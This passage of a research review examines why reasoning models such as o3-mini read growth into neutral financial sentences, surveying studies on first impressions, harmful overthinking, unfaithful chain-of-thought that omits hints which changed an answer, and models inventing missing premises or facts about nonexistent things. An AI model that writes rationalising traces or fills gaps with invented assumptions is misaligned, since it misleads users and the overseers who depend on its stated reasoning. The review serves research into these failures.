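If p(0) were already high and barely rose, the model would have leaned towards "positive" before it wrote anything. If p rose within the first 50 tokens and then levelled off, the error would come from starting to reason, and shortening the trace would help little. A continued rise up to 800 tokens would support the claim that longer reasoning causes the error. GPT-4.1's scores on the unanimous sentences look more like an early drop than a steady decline, because they fell slightly more with short reasoning than with long reasoning.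 The different definitions of "YES" may account for some of that drop.

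## How a model comes to rely on its own inferences

The fourth claim in the diagnosis is that o3-mini relied on its own inference over the text. This is a form of anchoring, which here means letting an early inference determine the answer instead of returning to the text. Vamvourellis and Mehta use the word in the opposite sense, to mean keeping a prediction tied to the sentence. The claim is about what happens inside a reasoning trace, so a wrong label followed by a plausible explanation is weak evidence for it.

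### A guess that becomes part of the input

Once a trace contains the statement "the company is expanding", the label depends on that statement as well as on the original sentence. Chat software marks where the user's text ends, so a model could learn to give its own text less weight, but the formula for the label, P(y | x, c), does not require it to.

In a hypothetical example, a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the event reading of "acquires", in which the company has just bought some offices, and 0.7 to the descriptive reading. It would answer "positive" with probability 0.8 under the event reading and 0.05 under the descriptive one.

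- Keeping the doubt: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275
- Treating the event reading as settled: 0.8

The probability of "positive" nearly triples, although the model has received no new information about the company. It has only written down one of its two readings and stopped using the other.

Committing to a reading biases the model towards "positive" only if the trace states the event reading more often than the evidence warrants. If the trace states the event reading in 30 runs out of 100, as the evidence warrants, and the descriptive reading in the other 70, the average probability over all runs is still 0.275. If it states the event reading in 60 runs out of 100, the average rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5. A question about the stock price could make the event reading more frequent, because a purchase gives the model much more to write about than a description does.

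Committing to one reading can add errors even without such a bias. Suppose the model always gives the label it finds most probable. Without a trace, "positive" has a probability of 0.275, so the model never chooses it. With a trace that commits to one reading, the model chooses "positive" in the 30 runs that commit to the event reading.

An experiment with swapped traces by Chen, Hu and colleagues suggests that models follow what is already in the trace. But a model can write down an inference and then discount it, as GPT-4o did in its short reasoning about the property company.

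### Two histories of the same wrong label

A wrong "positive" at the end of a trace could have come about in two quite different ways. The model might have leaned towards "positive" before it wrote anything, and then produced reasoning that defended this first impression. Or it might have read the sentence correctly at first and abandoned that reading as it reasoned. If a researcher could stop the trace at several points and ask for a label, the two histories would look like this:

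| Where the trace stops | Wrong first impression defended | Right early reading abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | Positive | Neutral |
| Early in the trace | Positive | Neutral |
| At the end | Positive | Positive |

Only the right-hand history fits the claim that the model relied on its own written inference rather than the text. In the left-hand history, the model had already misread the text before it began its reasoning trace, so turning off reasoning would not have prevented the error.

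### First impressions and what they do to a trace

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the guess that a model forms before it reasons, which the paper calls internal bias. The researchers measured this bias by closing the reasoning trace before it began and making the model answer at once, 64 times for each question. They then compared these answers with the one the model gave after reasoning. The tasks were counting letters in words, logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

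The direct answers were often wrong. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, got 55.8% of the letter-counting questions in Chinese right without reasoning and 99.2% with it. To see how the direct answers affected the length of the reasoning, the researchers split each set of questions in half by how far the direct answers were from the final one. The traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap. The models typically reached an answer at about the same point in both halves, which suggests that the questions were about equally difficult. The extra length came afterwards, when the models kept checking an answer that disagreed with their first guess.

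To test whether the first guess caused the extra checking, Dang and colleagues ran two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer, and let it continue with only its own reasoning to go on. If L is the usual length of the output, L′ the length after the deletion and F the point of the first answer, the share of later reasoning that disappeared is:

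r = (L − L′) ÷ (L − F)

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, L was 10,796 tokens, L′ was 7,706 and F was 5,023, so r was about 54%. It was between 31% and 36% on the other four sets. Accuracy fell by about half a point on the two letter-counting sets and rose on the other three, mainly because the model no longer got stuck repeating itself.

However, hiding the question not only removes the model's first guess but also prevents it from checking its answer against the question. The model may therefore stop simply because it has nothing to compare its answer with.

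The other intervention acts on the guess itself. The researchers took letter-counting questions on which the model's first guesses were close to its final answer. For each question, they trained the model on 50 statements of a wrong answer, then tested it on the same question. For comparison, they trained it on wrong statements about other questions. They also did the reverse, training the model on correct answers to questions where its first guesses had been far off.

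| Training before the test | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements about other questions | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Wrong statements about this question | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Correct statements about other questions | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Correct statements about this question | 412.1 | 76.6% |

A planted wrong answer made the reasoning 28% longer and lowered accuracy by about six points. This is the most direct evidence that a wrong first impression can survive reasoning and end up as the answer. The effect can be limited, however, since the model still reached the right count in 83.4% of cases. The researchers were studying wasted effort, and in most of their results the model corrects its first impression after using extra tokens. The model can also check a letter count by following a definite procedure, but it has no comparable way to detect a wrong reading of "acquires".

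*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) is closer to the idea that reasoning defends an answer the model already favours. It measures the strength of a model's belief by how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one answer before it reasons. When their beliefs were strong, models tended to write shorter reasoning that explained the favoured answer and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. They also relied less on that reasoning when choosing the final answer. These are correlations across questions, so an easy question could produce both the strong belief and the short reasoning.

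### Too little attention to the text, or too much

Dang and colleagues attribute the lasting influence of the first guess to excessive attention to the question. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. The weight on the question was low during most of the letter-counting traces, but it rose to more than four times its usual level when the model was about to write a word such as "wait", which begins a new round of checking. The model's internal activity over the question's tokens also predicted its direct answers well, so the researchers suggest that attending to the question again brings back the first guess.

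Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, also criticize the model's reliance on the question. They had a language model sort mathematics answers by type and found that nearly 60% of answers on the hardest set repeatedly verified something that was already correct. They attributed this to excessive deference to the user. To reduce it, they prompted the model to check whether the question was complete and, if it was, to answer in as few tokens as possible. Repeated checking fell from 62% to 38.2% of answers on the hardest set but rose from 5.9% to 17.2% on an easier one. Since the prompt also asked for brevity, even the fall is weak evidence that deference caused the repeated checking.

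In the diagnosis of o3-mini, the model paid too little attention to the sentence. In Dang and colleagues' account, the model returns to the question too often, and the question itself leads it to repeat the mistake. That account doesn't fit well with the idea that a model goes wrong by drifting away from its input.

The two ideas are compatible if a model can draw on the words of a sentence without checking what they mean. o3-mini could have returned to "acquires" many times and read it as news of a purchase each time. It would then have relied heavily on the text and still misread it. The printed explanations are consistent with this, since all of them refer to the acquisitions. Attention weights alone would not reveal the problem, because they show which tokens a model draws on, not how it interprets them.

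### Correct answers that models abandon

Caldarella and colleagues use the term harmful overthinking for cases in which a model abandons a correct reading. To measure it, they divide a trace into N steps at its line breaks and stop it after every step, including step 0, before any reasoning. At each stop, they add a sentence in which the model states that it has the answer, and record the answer it then gives. The first correct prefix is the shortest opening part of the trace that yields the correct answer, and τ is the number of steps in it. A question counts as harmful overthinking when such a prefix exists but the answer after all N steps is wrong. The harmful-overthinking rate, H, is the share of all questions that meet this condition.

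H was 3.9% for one image model on a set of science diagrams and 23.3% for another on mathematics problems with pictures. The tests also covered two language-only models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on the 2025 AIME problems. All figures in the table are percentages of questions.

| Model and test | Correct without reasoning | Correct after full reasoning | Correct at some point | H |
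|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

Qwen3 would have got half of its wrong GPQA answers right if someone had stopped it at the right moment. On AIME, the share was about 80%. Reasoning still helped both models a great deal overall, because it corrected many more answers than it turned wrong.

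The fourth column, which Caldarella and colleagues present as the accuracy of "optimal" stopping, always equals the third column plus H, because a question that was correct at some point is by definition either correct at the end or a case of harmful overthinking. The gap they emphasise between this accuracy and the accuracy after full reasoning is therefore just H, not a separate finding. Nobody could achieve the "optimal" accuracy in practice, since finding the right moment to stop requires knowing the answer.

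For each of 4,842 harmful traces from the image models, the researchers compared the last point at which the answer was correct with the complete trace. A separate language model sorted the errors into three types: visual (such as misreading or inventing something in the picture), logical (such as unsupported conclusions or unjustified changes of answer), and calculation (such as arithmetic mistakes). Calculation errors were not the most common type for any model on any test.

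One of the visual errors closely resembles the property-company case. The model was counting bricks and first gave the right answer, 6. It then falsely stated that two bricks were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to 5. The later arithmetic was consistent with the invented gap, much as o3-mini's remarks about revenue and investors are consistent with an invented expansion.

### Whether the early answers were lucky

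A model that changes its answer often enough will sometimes be right by accident. On a question with four options, five independent random guesses will include the correct answer 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of the time. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 125 steps, and Caldarella and colleagues checked the answer after each one. Answers at neighbouring steps are far from independent, but some of the 77.9% in the table could still be guesses that the model never had good reason to keep.

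The researchers reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is most likely to be right. On the image tests, however, the rate of harmful overthinking was 0.11 on multiple-choice questions and 0.24 on questions where the model had to produce its own answer. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that luck explains everything, but the two groups contain different questions. The ones without options may have been harder, which would give the model more chances to change its answer.

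They also repeated the analysis for one image model with different random seeds, a reworded stopping sentence and a different program for extracting the answers. The ranking of questions by how early the correct answer appeared stayed much the same. The measurement therefore looks reliable, but an easily guessed answer would also appear early every time.

The AIME results are harder to attribute to luck. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and Qwen3 needed about 30 steps on average to reach the correct one. Thirty random guesses would include the right answer only 3% of the time. A model's guesses are better than random, but the gap between 3% and 91.7% is very large.

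In sentiment labelling, luck would be a serious problem, because a trace that wavers among only three labels will soon pass through the correct one. A fair test would compare how often traces on neutral sentences pass through "neutral" and through "negative" on the way to "positive". If they passed through "neutral" no more often than "negative", the early "neutral" would mean little. Caldarella and colleagues regard their conclusions as strongest for questions with well-defined answers, and the label of a financial sentence is less certain than the answer to a mathematics problem.

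### An inference that appears early and disappears later

Kou and colleagues stopped traces in a similar way in their study of "some" and "or". For each of 300 sentences containing "some", they cut Qwen3-8B's trace after a set number of tokens, closed it and asked for an answer. The model read "some" as "not all" 35.8% of the time with an empty trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% by the end of the trace.

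Here the early reading adds "not all" to what the text says, and further reasoning removes it. If an early inference generally determined the answer, the "not all" reading should have persisted or become more common as the trace went on. The result is therefore evidence against anchoring as a general account of how these models reason, although a model might still anchor on other kinds of inference.

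The objection about luck does not apply to the rise and fall in these averages, because each figure comes from a single stopping point. It does apply to their finding that in 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces on "some", the model gave the "not all" reading at one or more of up to eight stopping points and the literal reading at the end. That share is larger than a single early check would produce, because the model had up to eight chances to give the "not all" reading.

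Two other models, Qwen3-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, showed a decline with no early rise. Most of Qwen3-32B's decline came after the first 128 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning fell from 61.5% to 9.0%. Kou and colleagues caution that stopping a trace changes the conditions under which the model answers, so the results show the answer the model would give if stopped at each point, not what it privately "believed". The same caution applies to Caldarella and colleagues' results, because their models were also made to answer early.

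### Why the property company cannot settle the matter

o3-mini's four "positive" labels for the property sentence may look like a stubborn first impression, but a hidden trace came before each of them. That trace could have begun with "positive" and justified it. It could equally have begun by noting that the sentence was only a description and then talked itself out of that view.

The explanations in *Reasoning or Overthinking* can't show how o3-mini reached its label, because it wrote them after its hidden reasoning, when it may already have chosen one. Little in this sentence besides "acquires" supports "positive", so an explanation of that label would probably mention growth through acquisitions however the model had reached it.

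The length of the hidden trace doesn't show which label the model started from either. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that long traces often reflect a conflict between the first guess and later reasoning, which could happen whichever label came first.

GPT-4o's answers are more informative because it has no reasoning beyond what it writes out. If we treat its direct answer of "neutral" as its answer at step 0, its answer of "positive" after long reasoning meets Caldarella and colleagues' definition of harmful overthinking. But the comparison is weak because the two prompts also differed in wording and the paper prints only one answer to each.

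In its long reasoning, GPT-4o also never wrote down the neutral reading that it supposedly abandoned. It had already inferred in the first sentence that the company was expanding. The short reasoning began in almost the same way and still ended on "neutral", so the different label came from what the model wrote after the inference, rather than from writing the inference down.

### How well stated reasoning reflects what drives an answer

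Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information passing from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer. When reasoning is unfaithful, information passes straight from the prompt to the answer, and the trace is a rationalisation. A trace can agree closely with the answer in both cases, so agreement does not show which route the information took.

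One common test of a trace's faithfulness puts a hint in the prompt, such as a suggestion that a particular option is correct. If the model switches to that option and the trace doesn't mention the hint, the trace has left out something that changed the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites Young's (2026) evaluation of 12 open models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size.

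The word "headline" in the financial prompts may have acted as such a hint. o3-mini's explanations refer to "the headline" but never give it as a reason for reading the sentence as news. Models rarely acknowledge hints, so this omission is poor evidence that the word had no influence.

Reasoning models do seem better in this respect than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though it tested only one kind of hint, a user's suggested answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier research indicates that a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, but labelling a plain sentence usually doesn't require a trace.

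In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between easy and difficult questions. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer far earlier than another language model could by reading the trace. The answer was in effect already settled, but the model kept writing as if it were not. On difficult science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine.

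The model backtracked in its trace almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change in its leaning. So if someone could read o3-mini's hidden trace and saw the model switch from "just a description" to "an expansion", that switch would probably reflect a real change in its leaning. If the model argued for "positive" throughout, the trace would be harder to interpret.

### Changing the trace to see whether the label follows

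Reading traces can therefore suggest a history but not establish it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion. The experimenter alters a step in the reasoning so that it conflicts with the prompt, and the answer depends on the trace if it follows the altered step rather than the prompt. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses the same approach, inserting errors into traces and measuring their effect on what the model writes next.

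This work generally treats dependence on the trace as desirable, because it lets people learn from the trace why the model answered as it did. For the property company, the same dependence is the alleged fault. A model that relied entirely on its trace when choosing the label could not detect that the trace had misdescribed the sentence. It would need to use the sentence directly as well.

Researchers could test the fourth claim on an open model by taking its traces on plain company descriptions and inserting one of two statements at the same point, either that the company is buying offices now or that the sentence describes its usual business. With the invented numbers from earlier, a model that treated its own text as settled would answer "positive" with probability 0.8 after the first statement and 0.05 after the second. A model that ignored its trace would stay at 0.275 in both cases.

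The inserted statements should come from the model's other traces on the same sentence, since it might respond differently to wording that isn't its own. Their position would also matter, because *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites research in which altering a step no longer affected the answer after about 70–85% of the trace. The test would also have to use financial sentences, because experiments reviewed in *Lie to Me* found that how much a trace influences the answer varies substantially from task to task.

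## Added assumptions in other reading tasks

As in labeling financial sentences, answers in many other reading tasks must stay within what the text supports. Added assumptions are easier to detect in some of these tasks. If researchers delete a necessary number from a mathematics problem or ask about a battle that never happened, any definite answer must contain something the model added. Most published tests use models from 2024 and 2025, and few change only the reasoning.

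### Problems with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and checked by hand that the problems could no longer be solved. In one GSM8K problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints 3 times a week, for a weekly total of 540 metres. Without the number of sessions, a reader can work out only that he runs 180 metres per session. To give a weekly total, a model would have to assume how often he trains.

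Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to a question Q that follow from the premises P, and let P′ be the same premises with one taken out. The question has a missing premise when:

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

The complete problem has exactly one answer, while the incomplete one has none or several. Similarly, the sentence about Pacific Office Properties Trust does not give enough information to determine whether the company is growing.

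The right response is to abstain, which here means pointing out the gap and either declining to answer or asking for the missing number. The table shows how often six models abstained and how many tokens they wrote on average. The first two are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models.

| Model | Abstained on incomplete problems | Tokens, incomplete | Tokens, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
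| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 24.6% | 2,302 | 519 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

o3-mini, the model that read an expansion into the property sentence, abstained about half as often as GPT-4o. GPT-4o wasn't just readier to decline in general, since it abstained on only 0.5% of the complete problems. But o1 is a reasoning model too, and it abstained more often than GPT-4o. A comparison between related models is more informative. s1.1-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B with further training in reasoning, and it abstained on 16.0% of the incomplete problems, compared with 44.0% for the original.

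The simplest question in the study was "What is the value of a?", with no other information. DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. On the incomplete school problems, its output contained "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" 44.7 times on average, compared with 4.3 times on the complete ones. The output was less than three times as long, so length alone doesn't explain the tenfold increase. Fan and colleagues describe models that propose one assumption after another and keep guessing what the user meant.

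In 95.5% of its traces on the incomplete problems, DeepSeek-R1 raised the possibility that the problem had no solution, on average at about the second step. It abstained on only 16.5%, so in at least 79% of cases it raised this possibility but did not abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

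Here the model seems to start with the right reading and later abandon it, which is the second of the two possible explanations for o3-mini's label. But the evidence is weaker than the 95.5% suggests. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o mark every step that expressed doubt, and they reported suspicion rates only for incomplete problems, so a model that voiced doubts about every problem would also score close to 100%.

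### A wider test of when models decline to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner doesn't mention. A model that assumed a weight of 10 kg would recommend 50 mg, twice the prescribed dose for a 5 kg dog.

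To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models, s1.1-32B and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average and often invented the missing context. They were also worse at abstaining on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because a small language model classified the answers as abstaining or not, and it matched human judgements 88% of the time.

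The same study varied the length of s1.1-32B's reasoning by stopping it after 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, the model answered more of the solvable questions correctly, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. The Llama-based model showed the same trend, but changing o1's effort level gave mixed results. The evidence that training in reasoning makes models worse at abstaining is therefore stronger than the evidence that longer traces do.

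Training stages other than reasoning training can also reduce abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, reduced abstention. But on questions with missing context, abstention dropped most sharply during supervised fine-tuning, two stages earlier. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning examples contained few incomplete questions, which would teach a model that every question has an answer.

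Models can also learn the habit from another model's answers. Fan and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to unsolvable formulas. It then wrote longer answers to school problems and declined to answer less often when a number was missing.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

A model has to invent a value in a missing-premise problem, but in an altered version of a familiar puzzle it can take an assumption from the original. In the original river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can carry only one of them at a time, which takes seven crossings. If the boat has room for all three, the farmer needs one crossing. A model that still answers "seven" has added back the original one-item limit.

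Wrong answers to such puzzles are unusually informative because "seven" would point to the familiar version, while "three" would suggest some other mistake. Gema and colleagues' disguised puzzles had a similar effect, which suggests that a model that recognises a puzzle can add assumptions that aren't in the text, however long its trace is.

Models catch more obvious mismatches more easily. Fan and colleagues made 300 problems by pairing the story from one problem with the question from another, such as a story about Paco's cookies followed by "How many pencils does she have?" GPT-4o abstained on 96.3% of them, o3-mini on 93.0% and DeepSeek-R1 on 84.3%. Reasoning training still seems to have made abstention less likely, since s1.1-32B abstained on 57.0% and the Qwen2.5 model it came from on 98.3%. These rates don't show whether the models, when they did answer, gave the number of cookies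 instead of pencils.

### Names that refer to nothing

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 things that don't exist. They made the names by recombining parts of real ones, as in "Battle for Wagner" or a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and kept only those that never appeared in a very large collection of text. For some questions, they asked whether the thing existed. For others, they assumed that it did and asked what it meant, when it began or where it took place. A model that gave a date for the Battle for Wagner would have accepted that the battle happened and invented a fact about it.

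The table gives the percentage of questions about invented technical terms for which each model supplied an answer. Lower is better. gpt-oss-20b and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are reasoning models, and the other two are not.

| Question | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 33.3 | 14.3 |
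| What does it mean? | 54.8 | 41.0 | 67.0 | 87.3 | 26.4 |
| When did it begin? | 55.0 | 30.5 | 43.1 | 69.3 | 0.9 |
| Where? | 72.7 | 43.9 | 59.0 | 85.3 | 3.6 |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models invent more than ordinary ones. Most of the ordinary models they tested did invent less, but one of them, Gemma 3 12B, invented more than any other model on every kind of question. The two ordinary models in the table also differ from each other more than either reasoning model differs from Gemma, except on questions about whether the thing existed. Comparing unrelated models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

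On all four kinds of question, gpt-oss-20b invented answers less often at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. It also invented names of events, places and works less often. Jung and Gonen suggest that the extra tokens help a model recall what it knows, which might include recalling nothing. However, they counted only runs that produced a final answer, and at medium effort the model tended to run out of tokens before finishing. If the unfinished runs would have ended in invented answers, the real improvement would be smaller.

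The wording of the question made a larger difference than the effort level. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b treated an invented term as real in 2.4% of cases when asked whether it existed, but supplied a place in 43.9% when asked where it was. The model could usually detect that the term was unfamiliar, but it often answered as if the term were real when the question presupposed that it was. Calling the property sentence a "headline" may have worked in the same way, by presupposing that the sentence contained news.

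Even a correct refusal can contain an added claim. The researchers read 64 answers in which models had abstained and found invented or false information about related topics in 17.2% of them. Some models assumed the invented name was a typo and described the real thing with a similar name. This is similar to restoring the familiar version of a puzzle, but the researchers counted it as abstaining because the model didn't describe the invented thing.

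### Summaries

Reasoning models do rather well at writing summaries that contain only what the source supports. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) compared the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 with GPT-4.1, which they tested under nine different prompts. Each model summarised 100 texts from each of eight collections, including news, conversations and scientific papers. GPT-5 had the highest average on both automatic measures of faithfulness, SummaC and AlignScore, which estimate how far the source supports the summary. Human raters also gave it the highest faithfulness score of the five systems they judged, 4.42 out of 5.

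GPT-5 tends to stay close to the source's wording, which probably raises its automatic scores. Given the human ratings, though, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

More reasoning nevertheless seemed to make GPT-5 less faithful. When Yuan and Zhang raised its reasoning effort from minimal to high on three of the collections, AlignScore fell steadily and SummaC fell less sharply, while the summaries stayed about as similar to human-written ones. So GPT-5 could add fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 and still add more at high effort than at minimal effort.

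A second test, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, shows why a fall in an automatic score needs checking. These are its scores on scientific papers:

| Reasoning budget (tokens) | AlignScore | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.878 | 0.483 |
| 256 | 0.976 | 0.476 |
| 1,024 | 0.747 | 0.532 |

Summaries written with the largest reasoning budget were the least faithful according to AlignScore but the most faithful according to SummaC. These rankings can't both be right, and neither score shows which claims a model added. On news articles and tables, the middle budget had the best AlignScore, so the score did not fall steadily as the budget grew.

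The clearest example of an added premise in the study comes from GPT-4.1. An article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks recommends a length of 2–3 inches for cooking and allows longer pieces if the reader will eat them raw. Using a prompting method that divided the article into parts, summarised each part and combined the results, GPT-4.1 gave 2–3 inches as the length for all the sticks. GPT-5 kept the distinction between raw and cooked vegetables, as did GPT-4.1 when simply asked for a summary.

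Yuan and Zhang blame the method, because splitting the article separated the length from its condition. But the human-written summary also omits the condition when it says to cut the vegetable into chunks 2–3 inches long. A person who shortens instructions may drop an exception on purpose, but the same omission counts as an error in a faithfulness test.

### Questions answered from several passages

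Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, studied questions that require facts from more than one passage. In one example, the first passage states that Dambar Shah was the father of Krishna Shah, the second states that Krishna Shah was the father of Rudra Shah, and the question asks for Dambar Shah's grandchild. The answer takes two "hops", one for each passage. A model that called Rudra the only grandchild would be adding an assumption. Consulting a third passage about Krishna's wife would be an unnecessary hop, but the model would still be using the text.

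To measure the second kind of excess, the study had people read 1,080 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on R1's output. They marked an answer as overthinking if it brought in unnecessary details from the relevant passages or kept checking the same fact. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets, they marked 36.7% of Claude's answers, 53.3% of DeepSeek-R1's and 61.7% of those from the smallest Qwen-based model. On the other two sets, the rates ranged from 12.0% to 41.3%.

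Yadav and colleagues describe overthinking as a systematic cause of wrong answers and write that it almost always led to one on the two easier datasets. But they report nearly perfect accuracy on one of these, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where they marked between 19% and 41% of answers as overthinking, so most of the marked answers must have been right. On MuSiQue, many wrong answers came with overthinking, but hard questions could cause both. They didn't test ordinary models for comparison, so the study can't show whether reasoning training increases overthinking.

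Two of its results are still relevant to the property sentence. Irrelevant hops did more damage when they came before or between the necessary ones than when they came afterwards, possibly because later steps build on them. The models also made more unnecessary hops when a question gave no clear sign of when to stop, and a plain description in financial news gives no obvious stopping point either. On questions that required an inference like the one about the grandchild, DeepSeek-R1 went beyond the necessary passages about 60% of the time. On questions that compared two clearly named things through an intermediate fact, all the models did so less than 20% of the time.

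### Tasks in which reasoning helps

Some reading tasks reward a model for going beyond the text. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A model sees the original post and one reply to it, then chooses which of four descriptions best fits what the poster will believe, feel or intend in their next message. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the researchers turned on reasoning in three sizes of Qwen3.5, a 2026 model.

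| Model size (parameters) | Emotion | Belief | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | −0.25 | −2.5 | −0.25 |
| 35 billion | +5.5 | −2.0 | −7.25 |
| 397 billion | +7.75 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Zamani and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps models identify emotions because the clues are subtle, but adds needless complexity to questions about beliefs because people state those more openly. The evidence for this is limited. Each score is based on 400 questions, so if the two sets of answers were independent samples, a change of less than about 6 or 7 points could plausibly be due to chance. Only the largest model's gain on emotion and the middle model's loss on intent reach that size.

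A model also can't do this task from the text alone, because the message that contains the answer is hidden. It has to guess how someone will react, just as it would have to guess investors' reactions if asked about a share price. If reasoning does make large models better at such guesses, the same skill could lead them to infer a reaction to a sentence that would provoke none.

Reasoning gives a clearer benefit when a model judges other models' answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses to a request. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, from 79.1% to 89.7%. Most of the gain came from reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code (77.1% to 96.1%) and from pairs of responses that were hard to tell apart (60.1% to 78.8%).

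Reasoning also made this model less sensitive to irrelevant information. In one test, the researchers added a sentence stating that one of the assistants volunteered at an animal shelter. The model's judgements stayed consistent 93.8% of the time with reasoning and 89.2% without it. By contrast, longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 less accurate in the counting task with distractors. The tasks differ, though, because a judge compares two complete answers and cannot use either one to check the claim about the shelter.

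On safety questions, a written list of criteria helped more than reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 95.3% with the list and no reasoning, and 87.7% with reasoning and no list. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because safety judgements depend on following a specific policy. PhraseBank labels also depend on specific rules, and the models in the financial experiment never received the rule against speculation.

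### What the affected tasks share

Models most clearly add a premise when the right answer leaves something open. The problem doesn't give James's weekly distance, the text gives no date for the Battle for Wagner, and the description of the property company contains no news. Each question still calls for a definite answer, and a model could plausibly fill the gap from general knowledge, for example by assuming that James trains three times a week.

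Such a premise is hard to catch because the text doesn't contradict it. A model that checks its answer for conflicts with the text will find none, however often it checks. It would have to check whether the text supports the premise. A model that drops the "not all" reading of "some" can check against an exact definition, and a judge comparing two calculations can redo them, but a model has no comparable way to determine that "acquires" is too little evidence of growth.

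The multi-passage questions fit this description less well, because their extra steps mostly use facts from the passages. Reasoning length doesn't separate the affected tasks from the others either. More reasoning made s1.1-32B less likely to abstain on one set of incomplete problems, while gpt-oss-20b invented fewer facts at medium effort than at low. Both models were given questions without an answer, so even within this group of tasks, the effect of longer reasoning depends on the model and on how the question is posed.

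## Ways to keep the answer tied to the text

Several remedies might help with an error like o3-mini's, but each should work only if a particular part of Vamvourellis and Mehta's explanation of the error is correct.

| Remedy | It should help if |
|---|---|
| Turning reasoning off or down | longer reasoning causes the error |
| Stopping early, or answering from an early point | the model starts with the right reading, then abandons it for its own inference |
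| Defining the labels, or giving worked examples | the label is wrong because the model applies a different standard from the annotators |
| Asking for the supporting words | the model adds an assumption without checking it against the sentence |

Most of the evidence about these remedies comes from tasks other than labelling financial sentences.

### Turning reasoning down

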